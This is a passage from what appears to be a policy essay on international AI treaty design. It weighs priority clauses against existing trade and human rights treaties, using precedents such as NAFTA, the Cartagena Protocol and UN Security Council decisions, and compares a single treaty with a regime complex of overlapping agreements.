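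Central institutions can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to influence only one body, although Cihon and colleagues note that powerful actors can also dominate a scattered system because they have the resources to attend every forum. If a prominent AI body failed publicly, governments might lose confidence in later, better proposals. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body could help but that locking in a poor one might be worse than fragmentation, and in 2020 they recommended monitoring existing arrangements first.

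Legal priority would make a badly designed AI treaty more harmful, because its flawed rules would override other treaties that worked. Cihon and colleagues suggest sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation as safeguards. The 2025 draft provides for a review conference every three years but has no expiry date.

### What a conflict clause can do

Under Article 30(2) of the Vienna Convention (FCDO, 1980), if a treaty specifies that it is subject to another treaty, or that it is not to be considered incompatible with it, the other treaty prevails. The Convention does not expressly cover a clause that gives a treaty priority over others.

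A priority clause can still take effect between the states that accept it, because they can generally change their obligations to each other by agreement. In the earlier chip example, the later-treaty rule already gives the AI treaty priority between A and B. A priority clause would also end any argument about which treaty is more specific, or whether trade and AI safety are the same subject matter.

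The clause would be less secure against future treaties. If all the members of the AI treaty later signed a trade agreement that contradicted it, they could give the trade agreement priority despite the clause. They can at least promise each other not to enter into conflicting commitments, as NATO's members did in Article 8 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949.

The AI treaty cannot take away the trade rights of C, which has not joined it. Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty can impose a duty on an outside state only if that state expressly accepts it in writing. Koskenniemi also concludes that conflict clauses may not affect third parties' rights, and he advises negotiators to aim each clause at specific provisions and, where appropriate, link it to a way of settling disputes.

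C's rights could change if the clause were added to the other treaty. If WTO members amended their agreement to make it subject to the AI treaty, the AI treaty would prevail under Article 30(2) among all members bound by the amendment, including those that had never joined the AI treaty. WTO members can also waive obligations in particular cases. Either way, the change has to go through WTO procedures, in which C has a say.

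### How earlier treaties worded it

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which applied between Canada, Mexico and the United States from 1994 to 2020, contained several kinds of conflict clause. Article 103, reproduced by the International Trade Administration (2023), gave NAFTA priority over the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, now part of WTO law, and over other agreements between the parties. This priority applied only "to the extent of the inconsistency" and only among the three countries, so a non-party such as Japan kept all its existing trade rights against each of them.

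Article 104 of NAFTA, as published on the Organization of American States website, made the agreement give way to listed environmental treaties, but only to their "specific trade obligations". The list included the treaties on endangered species and the ozone layer, and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste once it was in force for all three NAFTA countries. If a government had several equally effective and reasonably available ways to meet one of these trade obligations, it had to choose the one least inconsistent with NAFTA.

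These conditions came up in *S.D. Myers v. Canada*. In 1995 Canada banned exports of waste containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, and an American waste company sought compensation. Canada cited the Basel Convention, but in 2000 the arbitrators found that it had violated NAFTA. The United States had not ratified the Basel Convention, and the arbitrators added that even if it had, Canada should have chosen whichever effective measure was most consistent with open trade. A similar clause favouring an AI treaty would protect a refusal to sell chips if the treaty required it, but might not protect a broader ban that a government chose itself.

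Article 2103 of the *North American Free Trade Agreement* (World Trade Institute, 1992) gave tax conventions priority over NAFTA, without the condition about choosing the least inconsistent measure. Article 40 of the *North American Agreement on Environmental Cooperation*, NAFTA's environmental side agreement, left the parties' existing rights and obligations under other environmental agreements unchanged. The three governments thus ranked agreements differently depending on the subject, and AI negotiators could do the same.

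In 2020 the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced NAFTA. Its Article 1.3 lists seven environmental agreements, but not the Basel Convention. The USMCA's trade obligations "shall not preclude" a party from taking a measure to comply with one of the seven, provided that the measure's primary purpose is not to impose a disguised restriction on trade. The USMCA dropped NAFTA's test of the least inconsistent alternative, which makes it easier for a government to defend its choice of measure. It also permits parties to comply with the listed agreements instead of ranking the treaties outright, as NAFTA did.

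The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000), which covers trade in living genetically modified organisms, does not settle whether it ranks below trade law, because its negotiators could not agree. Exporters of modified crops wanted to preserve their trade rights, while the European Union and many developing countries did not want the Protocol to rank below trade law. The preamble therefore includes both positions. It states that the Protocol does not change rights and obligations under existing agreements, then adds that this is "not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements". In a 2006 dispute over European restrictions on modified crops, a WTO panel declined to take the Protocol into account because it did not bind all WTO members.

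Article 20 of UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions contains a similar compromise. Parties must consider the convention when they interpret other treaties or negotiate new ones, "without subordinating" it to any other treaty. But its second paragraph rules out any reading that modifies the parties' rights and obligations under other treaties, so a government could hardly use the convention to excuse a breach of trade law. The convention has had more effect on new agreements. The European Union drew on it when adding protocols on cultural cooperation to trade agreements with Caribbean states and South Korea.

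The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, has a clause that comes closer to giving it priority over other agreements. Under Article 18, the treaty does not prejudice a party's obligations under existing agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". Consistent obligations hardly need this protection, so the clause matters mainly because it leaves inconsistent ones unprotected. A party could not easily rely on an older defence agreement to justify hosting an ally's nuclear weapons. But the article does not specify who judges consistency or expressly state which obligation prevails, and it does not change the rights of an ally that has not joined the treaty. None of the nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations.

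### The Security Council route

A UN Security Council decision could bind states that refuse to join an AI treaty. Article 103 gives the UN Charter priority over other treaties. Koskenniemi concludes that this priority extends to the Council's binding decisions, and that these decisions may also prevail over customary law. A conflicting treaty rule becomes inapplicable to the extent of the conflict.

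In 1992, the International Court of Justice took the preliminary view that Libya's duty to carry out a Security Council decision prevailed over a 1971 aviation security convention. Britain and the United States had demanded that Libya surrender two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya read the convention as allowing it to try the suspects itself. The Council then ordered Libya to comply with the demands, and the Court refused Libya's request for interim protection.

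A similar decision on AI chips would largely solve A's problem with C. If the Council required all states to stop exporting them to unsupervised data centres, A could refuse C's order and rely on Article 103. Trade treaties often allow for this. The security exception in the World Trade Institute's NAFTA text lets a party act on its Charter obligations for international peace and security, and WTO law has a similar provision.

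The Council has already imposed general rules on dangerous technology. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, including through export controls. But the Council specified that the resolution's obligations should not be interpreted as conflicting with the main treaties on those weapons. The Council has also acted against a state that left a treaty, imposing sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test.

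The veto is the largest obstacle. A binding resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. Even if the United States and China led the coalition, any of the other three could block the resolution. A permanent member could also veto later enforcement against itself or an ally. If the resolution had no end date, a single permanent member could prevent its repeal, which might keep a numerical threshold in force long after it had stopped making technical sense.

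The wording of a resolution also matters, because Article 103 gives priority only to obligations, and a recommendation does not create any. The Charter requires the Council to act consistently with the UN's purposes and principles, and some courts have reviewed how states carry out the Council's measures.

The existing drafts make little use of this route. Under Miotti's treaty, governments would report suspected projects to the Council. Scher and colleagues list an appeal to the Council among the steps that should normally come before force. In either case, that treaty's rules would gain priority only if the Council then adopted a binding decision.

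### Three possible clauses

An AI treaty could borrow from these precedents in at least three ways.

- **General priority.** "Between its parties, this treaty prevails over any other agreement that conflicts with it." This would settle the chip dispute between A and B and leave the fewest loopholes. It would also put every technical duty in the treaty above every other treaty, including those on human rights, and human rights courts would probably refuse to apply it that way.
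- **Limited priority.** "Between its parties, the limits on training and chip transfers prevail over the trade and investment agreements listed in an annex. Parties must choose the effective measure that least disturbs those agreements, and an independent panel decides disputes." This follows Koskenniemi's advice and borrows from NAFTA. It would cover the most dangerous activities, but negotiators would have to keep the list up to date, and *S.D. Myers* suggests that governments would sometimes lose arguments about which measures were necessary.
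- **Yielding.** "This treaty is subject to the UN Charter and to its parties' human rights treaties." Article 30(2) would then give those treaties priority. Researchers and companies would have more protection, but a member could cite a court ruling on privacy as a reason for refusing an inspection.

The limited clause has the strongest case because it applies only to rules that the argument from catastrophe supports. Negotiators could combine it with the yielding clause, since the two cover different treaties.

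### States that will not join

None of these clauses would excuse A from its trade obligation to C. Advocates of priority can fairly reply that a clause reduces conflicts, even if it cannot remove them all, because each new member brings another set of trading relationships under it. Members could also promise to share the cost of any compensation that one of them owed to a non-member, so that a small exporter would not have to pay alone for a policy that protected everybody.

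An overriding treaty works only if states join it, and Cihon and colleagues expect a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. Their example is the Paris Agreement, which negotiators weakened so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A clause placing an AI treaty above a country's trade agreements would give its parliament another reason to reject the treaty.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to use their influence to bring in nearly all other states, by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. The Montreal Protocol provides some support for this view. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-parties and set up a fund for poorer countries, and eventually every UN member joined. But substitutes for those chemicals were available, and nobody expected the chemicals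 to determine which countries would be rich or powerful. The World Internet Conference already complains that some countries use export controls and technological blockades for strategic advantage. States outside the treaty could easily see a chip embargo run by two powers the same way.

A general priority clause would be especially hard to accept in the 2025 draft, because the draft lets its Executive Council and Director-General change the rules without the other members' consent. A state that accepted the clause would place its other treaties below rules it had not yet seen and could not block. Negotiators could limit the priority to the text each state had ratified, but the Director-General's emergency changes would then not override other treaties.

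## The case for several overlapping agreements instead of one treaty

States that refuse to put one AI treaty above their other agreements might still sign several smaller ones. One could cover scientific assessment, another testing standards and a third chip controls, each with its own members and none with authority over the others. These agreements and the existing trade, data protection and human rights regimes would together form a regime complex. Supporters of this approach think states are more likely to accept it than a comprehensive treaty, and some think it would also govern AI better.

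### How political scientists came to defend regime complexes

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the idea in a 2004 study of plant genetic resources (seeds and other plant material with useful genes). Agricultural, environmental and intellectual property agreements all had rules on who could own or use this material, and no agreement ranked above the others. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the findings that old rules shaped new ones, governments steered talks towards the forums that favoured them, and parallel negotiations produced inconsistent rules.

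Most early work treated this kind of overlap as a problem. In 2009 Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier described how governments exploit it through forum shopping and "strategic inconsistency", which means creating a contradictory rule in one institution to weaken a rule in another.

Victor and the political scientist Robert Keohane took a more favourable view of the climate regime in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010, final version 2011). They placed international institutions on a continuum from a single institution with a hierarchy of rules to scattered institutions with almost no links. A regime complex lies in between, because its parts are linked but have no overall design. Keohane and Victor expect a comprehensive regime only when nearly all the most powerful actors have similar interests across a broad subject.

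The Kyoto Protocol was supposed to grow into a comprehensive climate regime, but it placed no obligations on developing countries and the United States never ratified it. Some narrower efforts did more. According to studies that Keohane and Victor cite, the Montreal Protocol had a much bigger effect on warming gases than Kyoto did. In 2009 the G20 agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, and the World Bank was setting up a fund against deforestation while UN talks on the subject had stalled. But a six-country partnership on clean technology, which the United States created after abandoning Kyoto, achieved little, partly because officials in Washington were hostile to any climate policy.

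Keohane and Victor compared a regime complex with the comprehensive treaty that governments would actually accept, rather than with an ideal one. They thought the complex would be better only if it met certain criteria.

Later scholars asked why some regime complexes work better than others. Henning and Pratt (2020), in *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes*, compared complexes by whether some institutions defer to others and whether the institutions do different jobs. A complex with both features is integrated, and one with neither is fragmented. Henning and Pratt therefore reject the usual definition of a regime complex as a set of institutions without hierarchy. An informal hierarchy can develop even if no treaty creates one. In climate policy, for example, *Order out of Chaos* used network analysis to show that private carbon standards were anchored in public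 rules and that some had more authority than others.

A division of labour can develop in a similar way. Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude argue that competing over the same issues harms institutions and their members, so institutions gradually adjust what they do to avoid it. If they are right, the WTO and an AI treaty body would not need a clause ranking one above the other. The WTO might let the treaty body decide which chips are dangerous, while the treaty body stayed out of the rest of the electronics trade. But their theory describes how institutions tend to behave over time, and it does not give an exporter with a disputed order a legal answer.

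### What several agreements could offer

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, applies this theory to AI. It gives the future regime complex four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and promoting collective security. Klein and Patrick give three reasons for dividing these functions among several institutions.

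With several agreements, governments can work on different problems at the same time, so a deadlock over military AI need not delay a scientific assessment. Membership can also vary with the task. A scientific panel is more credible if it includes almost every country, while a group that coordinates chip suppliers needs only the countries that supply them. Many governments already belong to several groups. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts fourteen of its twenty jurisdictions in the Global Partnership on AI and sixteen among the Friends of the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative, so at least ten must take part in both.

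Klein and Patrick's remaining reason is that a complex can make progress before anyone has negotiated a treaty. Governments can begin with declarations and voluntary codes, then turn the useful parts into law. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, add that small agreements can build trust between states and let rules adapt as the technology changes. Small agreements also let states experiment. If two groups tried different ways of checking how a data centre used its chips, others could adopt whichever worked better. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, also favour expanding the existing network of institutions over consolidating it.

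The 2025 draft agreement gets its flexibility by letting the Executive Council change the rules for every member. With several agreements, each government would instead choose which ones to join. A European government that could not reconcile monitoring researchers' employment with its human rights obligations could stay out of the agreement requiring it and still accept limits on training. Under the 2025 draft, that government would have to refuse the whole treaty, or join and breach either the treaty or its human rights obligations.

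But separate agreements also create more combinations of members and outsiders. Five AI agreements with different memberships could leave an exporting state with incompatible duties to more partners than a single treaty covering the same states would. Governments can avoid conflicts more easily when they sign separate agreements, but the conflicts that remain are harder to resolve.

### The AI regime complex so far

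International organisations have produced many rules on AI, most of them voluntary. Tallberg and colleagues used a Council of Europe inventory that recorded 166 initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, and 154 by national authorities. The international total overtook the national one in 2020. They proposed classifying AI governance by whether rules cover AI generally or one use of it, whether one institution dominates, whether the rules are binding, whether they come from governments or private bodies, and whether they concern military AI. They concluded that the field was heavily decentralised and relied mainly on non-binding rules.

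Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, maps AI governance along dimensions from the wider literature and compares it with other international issues. Geith's earlier conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, names four of these dimensions (scale, diversity, density and hierarchy) and uses a new dataset to track AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. Geith has also coded more than a hundred institutions with Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found a field with no hierarchy, only a weak division of labour and most of its activity in Europe.

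The field is therefore close to the fragmented end on Henning and Pratt's two measures. Having many agreements does not by itself make a regime complex effective, and the orderly version its supporters describe does not yet exist. Roberts and colleagues call the current arrangement a "weak" regime complex. They blame international institutions that have adapted badly to more members and harder problems, and rivalry between states that see AI as a source of power. Some of the separation is harmless, since negotiators working on autonomous weapons have little need to coordinate with engineers writing risk standards for businesses. Participation is also uneven. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part continuously in the most important forums.

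The table applies Keohane and Victor's six criteria to AI to show where the weaknesses lie. A Belfer Center policy brief sets out the criteria, and most of the evidence comes from Roberts and colleagues.

| Criterion | What it requires | AI arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The parts are compatible and reinforce each other | The G7 drew on the work of other bodies for its Hiroshima Process, but most institutions work separately |
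| Accountability | Others can hold a state or company to a standard and penalise it for falling short | Most commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty |
| Effectiveness | The rules are appropriate and compliance is reasonable | By 2023, fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with it on putting the policies into practice |
| Determinacy | The rules are clear enough to support costly, long-term investments | All G20 members endorse "fairness", but the EU and China draw opposite conclusions about facial recognition |
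| Sustainability | The arrangement can last | Competition between the United States and China strains cooperation |
| Epistemic quality | The rules reflect sound knowledge and change with it | Expert assessments exist, but the technology moves quickly |

A limit on training would depend heavily on accountability and determinacy, which are among the weakest entries in the table. A government would be unlikely to stop a profitable data centre project unless it knew exactly what the limit was and expected its rivals to be penalised for exceeding it. Evidence from the climate complex is only modestly reassuring. Roberts and colleagues cite research finding that the boldest climate pledges have also been the most credible, but *Accountability challenges in the transnational regime complex for climate change* describes monitoring as an urgent problem and the use of sanctions as poorly understood.

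Roberts and colleagues would strengthen the complex by aligning institutions' targets, sharing more information and creating ways to resolve conflicts between them. They suggest the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, as a temporary source of expert guidance, preferably with a mandate from the more representative G20. This might help with standards, but it would be harder to agree on a body to settle a dispute over chips between a member of an AI agreement and an outsider, because both governments would have to accept its authority.

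### Tasks that need one rule

Henning and Pratt summarise a theory by Tana Johnson and Johannes Urpelainen about when states combine regimes. If cooperation on one part of a problem helps with another, states can leave the two regimes separate and still benefit. If it undermines the other part, states have to integrate the regimes to gain anything. The theory predicts what states will do, but it can also be used to sort the tasks in AI governance.

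Scientific advice suits a system of overlapping agreements. One country's assessment of AI risks does not make another's less accurate, and disagreement between panels can show where the evidence is thin. Klein and Patrick warn against copying the UN climate panel too closely, because its assessments take six to seven years. They prefer several smaller panels, like the three that advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol. They expected a scientific body to come first because the task is relatively technical. By mid-2026, Guey and colleagues listed a UN scientific panel on AI among the institutions already operating.

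Incident reporting works similarly. Each extra country that reports a dangerous failure gives the others useful information, even if some countries report nothing. In 2024 the OECD was already tracking AI incidents and working on a framework for direct reporting. Klein and Patrick thought a crisis-response system might be more feasible in the short term than other security measures.

Some variety in standards is also tolerable. Aviation, health and nuclear energy need different rules for AI, and each already has an international organisation that could write them. Different standards for the same product are a bigger problem, because a company can choose the least demanding one.

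Variation in the rules is a much bigger problem for a cap on training. If one group of states sets the limit at 10^24 operations and another at 10^25, a company that wants to exceed the lower limit can move its training to the second group. The lower limit then does little except drive business away from the first group. Open trade in chips would undermine both limits by supplying data centres in countries that have neither. Under Johnson and Urpelainen's theory, harmful interactions like these should push states to integrate the rules.

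Integration could still be limited to that one subject. A binding agreement on training and chips could exist alongside a separate scientific panel and a voluntary reporting scheme. Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to split up the 2025 draft. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about how much the binding agreement must cover.

Roberts and colleagues argue against a powerful central agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They point out that people disagree about what counts as harm from AI, that AI affects every sector, and that it lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology. These are good reasons not to put all AI policy under one agency. The bottleneck argument is weaker for large training runs, because one company makes most of the advanced chips these runs need.

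An informal group of suppliers would be a compromise. The 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group follow common export guidelines without a treaty. If chip exporters did the same, their arrangement would create no treaty duty to refuse a sale that another treaty required. But an exporter that followed the guidelines might still breach trade law. Klein and Patrick also see a political risk, because China could respond to controls aimed at it by undermining them and forming its own AI alliances.

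### The weakest participant

If safety depends on the least careful developer, several overlapping agreements could leave the world almost as exposed as no agreement at all. Tallberg and colleagues note that states with less regulation might gain a competitive edge and start a race to the bottom. Under separate agreements, states could easily join the scientific panel and collect the benefits while declining the cap. This objection is strongest for those who share Scher and colleagues' view that superintelligence must not appear even once.

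Klein and Patrick's model for raising standards among outsiders is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no treaty, but it assesses countries' laws and lists those that fail to cooperate, and banks then tend to do less business with the listed countries. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. A similar group for AI could rate countries and discourage companies from investing in those with lax rules. *Strengthening the transnational regime complex for climate change* recommends a related tactic, in which organisers support and steer groups outside government to put pressure on reluctant states.

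These methods can influence a small country that needs foreign investment, but they would have much less effect on the United States or China, which have large companies and markets of their own. Rival groups could also copy them. Guey and colleagues interpret the cooperation organisation that China proposed in 2025 as the start of a second pole in AI governance, open to any state and focused on development, while Western-led bodies tend to select members by shared values and concentrate on rights and safety. A low rating from one group might do little harm to a country that the other group welcomed.

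Supporters of overlapping agreements can also answer that only a few participants matter. In 2024 Roberts and colleagues judged that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, because they had so much of the capacity to develop AI. On this view, a small group with strict rules is safer than a universal treaty with weak ones. However, the three still disagreed about what those rules should be, and their lead over everyone else protects the world only while advanced training remains expensive.

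*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) is more pessimistic. It accepts that regime complexes describe the governance of commercial AI fairly well, but holds that governments pursuing artificial general intelligence for strategic advantage fall outside them. It also expects structural obstacles to defeat comprehensive regimes and universal moratoriums. This gives little support to the case for a single treaty, because a great power that stayed out of a small agreement due to rivalry would probably stay out of a large one for the same reason.

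Perhaps the best reply is that partial agreements can help states reach a binding one later. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 but gained substantive powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Scientific panels and reporting schemes could similarly give governments the shared evidence and working relationships needed to negotiate a cap. Governments may have less time with AI, because on the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 177,000 over eleven years.

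## The case that existing commitments should limit an AI treaty

Some of the new rules will conflict with commitments governments have already made, whether they negotiate one AI agreement or several. Many trade lawyers, human rights advocates and developing countries think the existing commitments should normally take priority. Their statements are mostly about current export controls and AI regulation, not the 2025 draft agreement. The same reasoning applies to the draft because it would turn a few countries' chip controls into a worldwide system.

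### Safety as a cover for protection

Trade lawyers worry that governments can label measures as safety rules when the aim is to shelter their own chip industry or hold back a rival's. In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, urges parliaments to check whether security measures are becoming "blanket justifications for protectionism". He wrote the paper for a conference of parliamentarians linked to the WTO's March 2026 ministerial meeting in Cameroon.

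Benifei thinks such restrictions can do damage even when they are legal. The trading system is meant to provide predictable conditions of competition, and a licensing decision that cuts off the supply of chips can undermine that predictability even if tariffs stay the same. If governments make security restrictions broad, frequent and open-ended, their partners will respond with their own, and supply chains will split into competing blocs.

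The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) says that a government may restrict trade for aims such as protecting human life, but should have to show that the measure is clearly linked to the aim, does not discriminate or disguise protectionism, and has no reasonably available alternative that restricts trade less. The report gives the views of the WTO's secretariat, not those of its members.

These demands allow a chip embargo if no milder measure would work. Some details of the 2025 draft would be harder to reconcile with them. Benifei wants reviewers to ask whether restrictions are "targeted, proportionate and time-bounded", but the draft has no expiry date, and its authorisation rule covers ordinary electronics made with 28-nanometre processes.

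The lawyers Shweta Kushe and Shivangi Mugdha argue in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (2025) that a global AI treaty is improbable because the United States, the EU and China regulate AI on such different principles. They would instead add to existing trade commitments by putting AI chapters in trade agreements. Partners would give each other predictable, affordable and non-discriminatory access to computing "to the extent possible", and would announce chip export controls in advance unless national security was urgently at stake.

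If governments took this advice, a later AI treaty could contradict promises made specifically about AI chips. Few such promises exist now. Kushe and Mugdha count only 18 trade agreements with provisions on AI, and most of those provisions are aspirational.

### Rights as the baseline

Human rights advocates care most about the commitments that protect individuals. In *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025) interpret the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to mean that rights exist before any state recognises them. On that view, governments cannot bargain away these rights in a later treaty the way they could a tariff cut.

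Kriebitz and Corrigan distinguish between absolute and relative rights. A government may not suspend an absolute right, such as freedom from torture or slavery, even in an emergency. It may limit a relative right by law if the limit is proportionate to an aim such as public safety. The 2025 draft mostly affects relative rights, including privacy and free expression, so a government could restrict AI researchers if it could show the restriction was proportionate.

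People can make this case and still support an AI treaty. Kriebitz and Corrigan promote one of their own, the Munich Convention on AI, Data, and Human Rights, which more than 50 experts helped to develop. It would prohibit harmful uses of AI. They want the UN Human Rights Council to start global discussions on a binding text.

Rights advocates also distrust emergency powers because governments have abused such powers. *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, published by the Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights at Harvard, cites Hong Kong. Beijing imposed a National Security Law on the city in 2020, and the authorities have since arrested pro-democracy activists, lawmakers and journalists. A court sentenced the newspaper owner Jimmy Lai, aged 78, to twenty years in prison. According to the commentary, the same legal framework governs data access and the regulation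 of online platforms.

Hong Kong is limited evidence about an AI treaty, because the law there is national and was used against political opponents. But it is relevant to Article IX of the 2025 draft, which could let American and Chinese officials interview researchers. A researcher who had criticised Beijing might reasonably fear such an interview, even if the questions were meant to cover only computing.

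### States with chips and states without

Benifei warns of a "two-speed AI economy", in which developing countries import models and platforms they can hardly adapt to their own languages, industries and public needs. They would also have little influence over the technical standards that determine who can sell where.

In simulations by the WTO secretariat, AI raises incomes by 8 percent in low-income economies and 14 percent in high-income economies by 2040 if the low-income economies fail to catch up in digital technology. If they close half of the infrastructure gap and adopt AI more widely, their gain is 15 percent. Data centres need chips, so a poor country outside an AI treaty would have difficulty reaching the better result under a chip embargo, although the simulations did not model one.

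Joining the treaty would not remove the complaint. Under the 2025 draft, a company that had trained a model with 10^25 operations before the agreement could keep it, while a newcomer could not train one with more than 10^24. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods would make up for that tenfold difference in about two years. But the draft's research bans are meant to stop those improvements, and the more effective the bans were, the longer the early developers would keep their lead.

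In the UN General Assembly's 2026 debate, 128 of 194 delegations discussed AI, up from five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, concluded that AI governance "must prevent a new divide".

China has pressed a broader version of this complaint in the UN General Assembly since 2021. That year it introduced the resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), which passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. In a longer 2024 version, the Assembly recognised an "inalienable right of all States" to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. It also noted with concern the "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports, especially to developing countries, and urged states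 to drop any that were incompatible with their obligations.

The 2024 resolution is not binding. It names nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but not AI, so the link to AI chips comes from Chinese officials. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024) includes electronics among the technologies every country needs to develop. The General Assembly adopted the resolution for the fourth time in early December 2026. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who connected the resolution to the rapid development of AI and condemned attempts to build a "technological iron curtain".

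The ministry's working paper treats peaceful use as part of every state's right to development, not as a reward for accepting non-proliferation duties. It also argues that export controls, though defended as affecting less than one percent of world trade, cover the advanced equipment that poorer countries need to catch up.

The ministry accepts, however, that states may control dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) "as necessary". The 2024 resolution favours addressing proliferation through universal, non-discriminatory agreements negotiated by many states. An AI treaty could fit that description if every state could join on equal terms. The 2025 draft does not offer equal terms, and by signing it China would help run the kind of restricted supply system it now condemns.

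China does not speak for all developing countries. The 2024 draft resolution before the UN General Assembly had 28 sponsors, including Nigeria, Pakistan and Russia, but not Brazil, India, Indonesia or South Africa. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russia's deputy envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, said AI should not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies (Алешин, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*).

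EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful role in setting AI rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer states to take part properly in the next global dialogue on AI governance, and Paraguay voted against the draft.

### Where these commitments collide

Free trade and human rights conflict most clearly over data. The WTO secretariat's index of openness to AI trade counts limits on cross-border data flows as restrictions, alongside barriers to trade in goods and services. A law that keeps personal data in the country would therefore lower that country's openness rating, though a privacy advocate might see the law as a basic safeguard.

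Several trade agreements also forbid governments to demand source code as a condition of selling mass-market software. Software exporters rely on these clauses, which could block inspections that rights advocates want. Kushe and Mugdha point out that the clauses leave open whether a government can demand model weights (a trained model's parameters) or safety documents, and they want future agreements to guarantee access to audit records for high-risk systems. Benifei also sees a tension between protecting code and allowing oversight.

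Trade lawyers also criticize developing countries. On the secretariat's index, middle-income economies tend to have the most restrictive policies, and some low-income economies may charge tariffs of up to 45 percent on goods used for AI. Removing those barriers would give local companies cheaper equipment, though governments may want the revenue or the freedom to protect young industries.

China's resolutions also claim a right for states, while human rights law protects people from states. The Carr-Ryan commentary argues that regulation increases repression where a government has strong AI capabilities and weak commitments to rights. Someone who accepts that argument might want certain governments to have fewer chips, despite the Assembly's resolutions on peaceful exchange.

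Making an AI treaty yield to all existing commitments would leave some hard choices unmade, because those commitments can conflict with each other. For example, an inspector who wanted to copy training data might face a privacy rule against the transfer and a trade rule in favour of it.

### Consent, reliance and weaker parties

Despite these disagreements, the trade, rights and development arguments all rest on the premises that governments consented to the existing rules, that other people have planned around them, and that those with the least power usually lose most when a strong state abandons the rules.

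In the earlier chip example, state C opened its market when it joined the WTO and received trading rights against A in return. Its companies may have built data centres because they expected to buy A's chips. If A could cancel those rights by signing a treaty with B, C would have opened its market for very little in return. B should worry too, because an AI treaty would also require A to keep a promise after it had become burdensome.

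The argument from consent and reliance is strongest in trade, where governments exchanged binding concessions. The case for human rights commitments rests more on protecting the weak. The argument from consent is weakest for the peaceful-uses resolutions. Fewer than half of the states that took part in the 2021 vote supported the text, and it is hard to argue that a government that voted against it promised anything.

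Those who would give an AI treaty priority can reply that governments did not anticipate the danger when they made the old rules. Governments agreed the main rules on trade in goods in 1947 and adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Agreeing to open trade in machinery does not obviously mean agreeing to the spread of a technology that might kill everyone.

The Vienna Convention contains a narrow version of this reply. Under Article 62, a state may end or leave a treaty after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining duties. Courts have been reluctant to accept such claims. Hungary made one when it tried to abandon a dam project on the Danube, partly because of new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice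 rejected the argument in 1997, holding that advances in such knowledge had not been completely unforeseen.

The exceptions in trade law and the permitted limits on rights that are not absolute make some allowance for dangers that nobody predicted, which weakens the claim that existing law cannot cope with AI. But they generally require a government to connect its measure to a real danger, which is difficult when the catastrophe has never happened. If a court insisted on proof from past disasters, a government could not provide it until it was too late to prevent the first one.

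The reply is weakest against absolute rights. The Universal Declaration was drafted three years after the Second World War by people who knew what governments could do to people in the name of national survival. The reply also doesn't address developing countries' demand for a vote and a share of the benefits, which would be just as reasonable if no trade treaty existed.

### Evidence that could change minds

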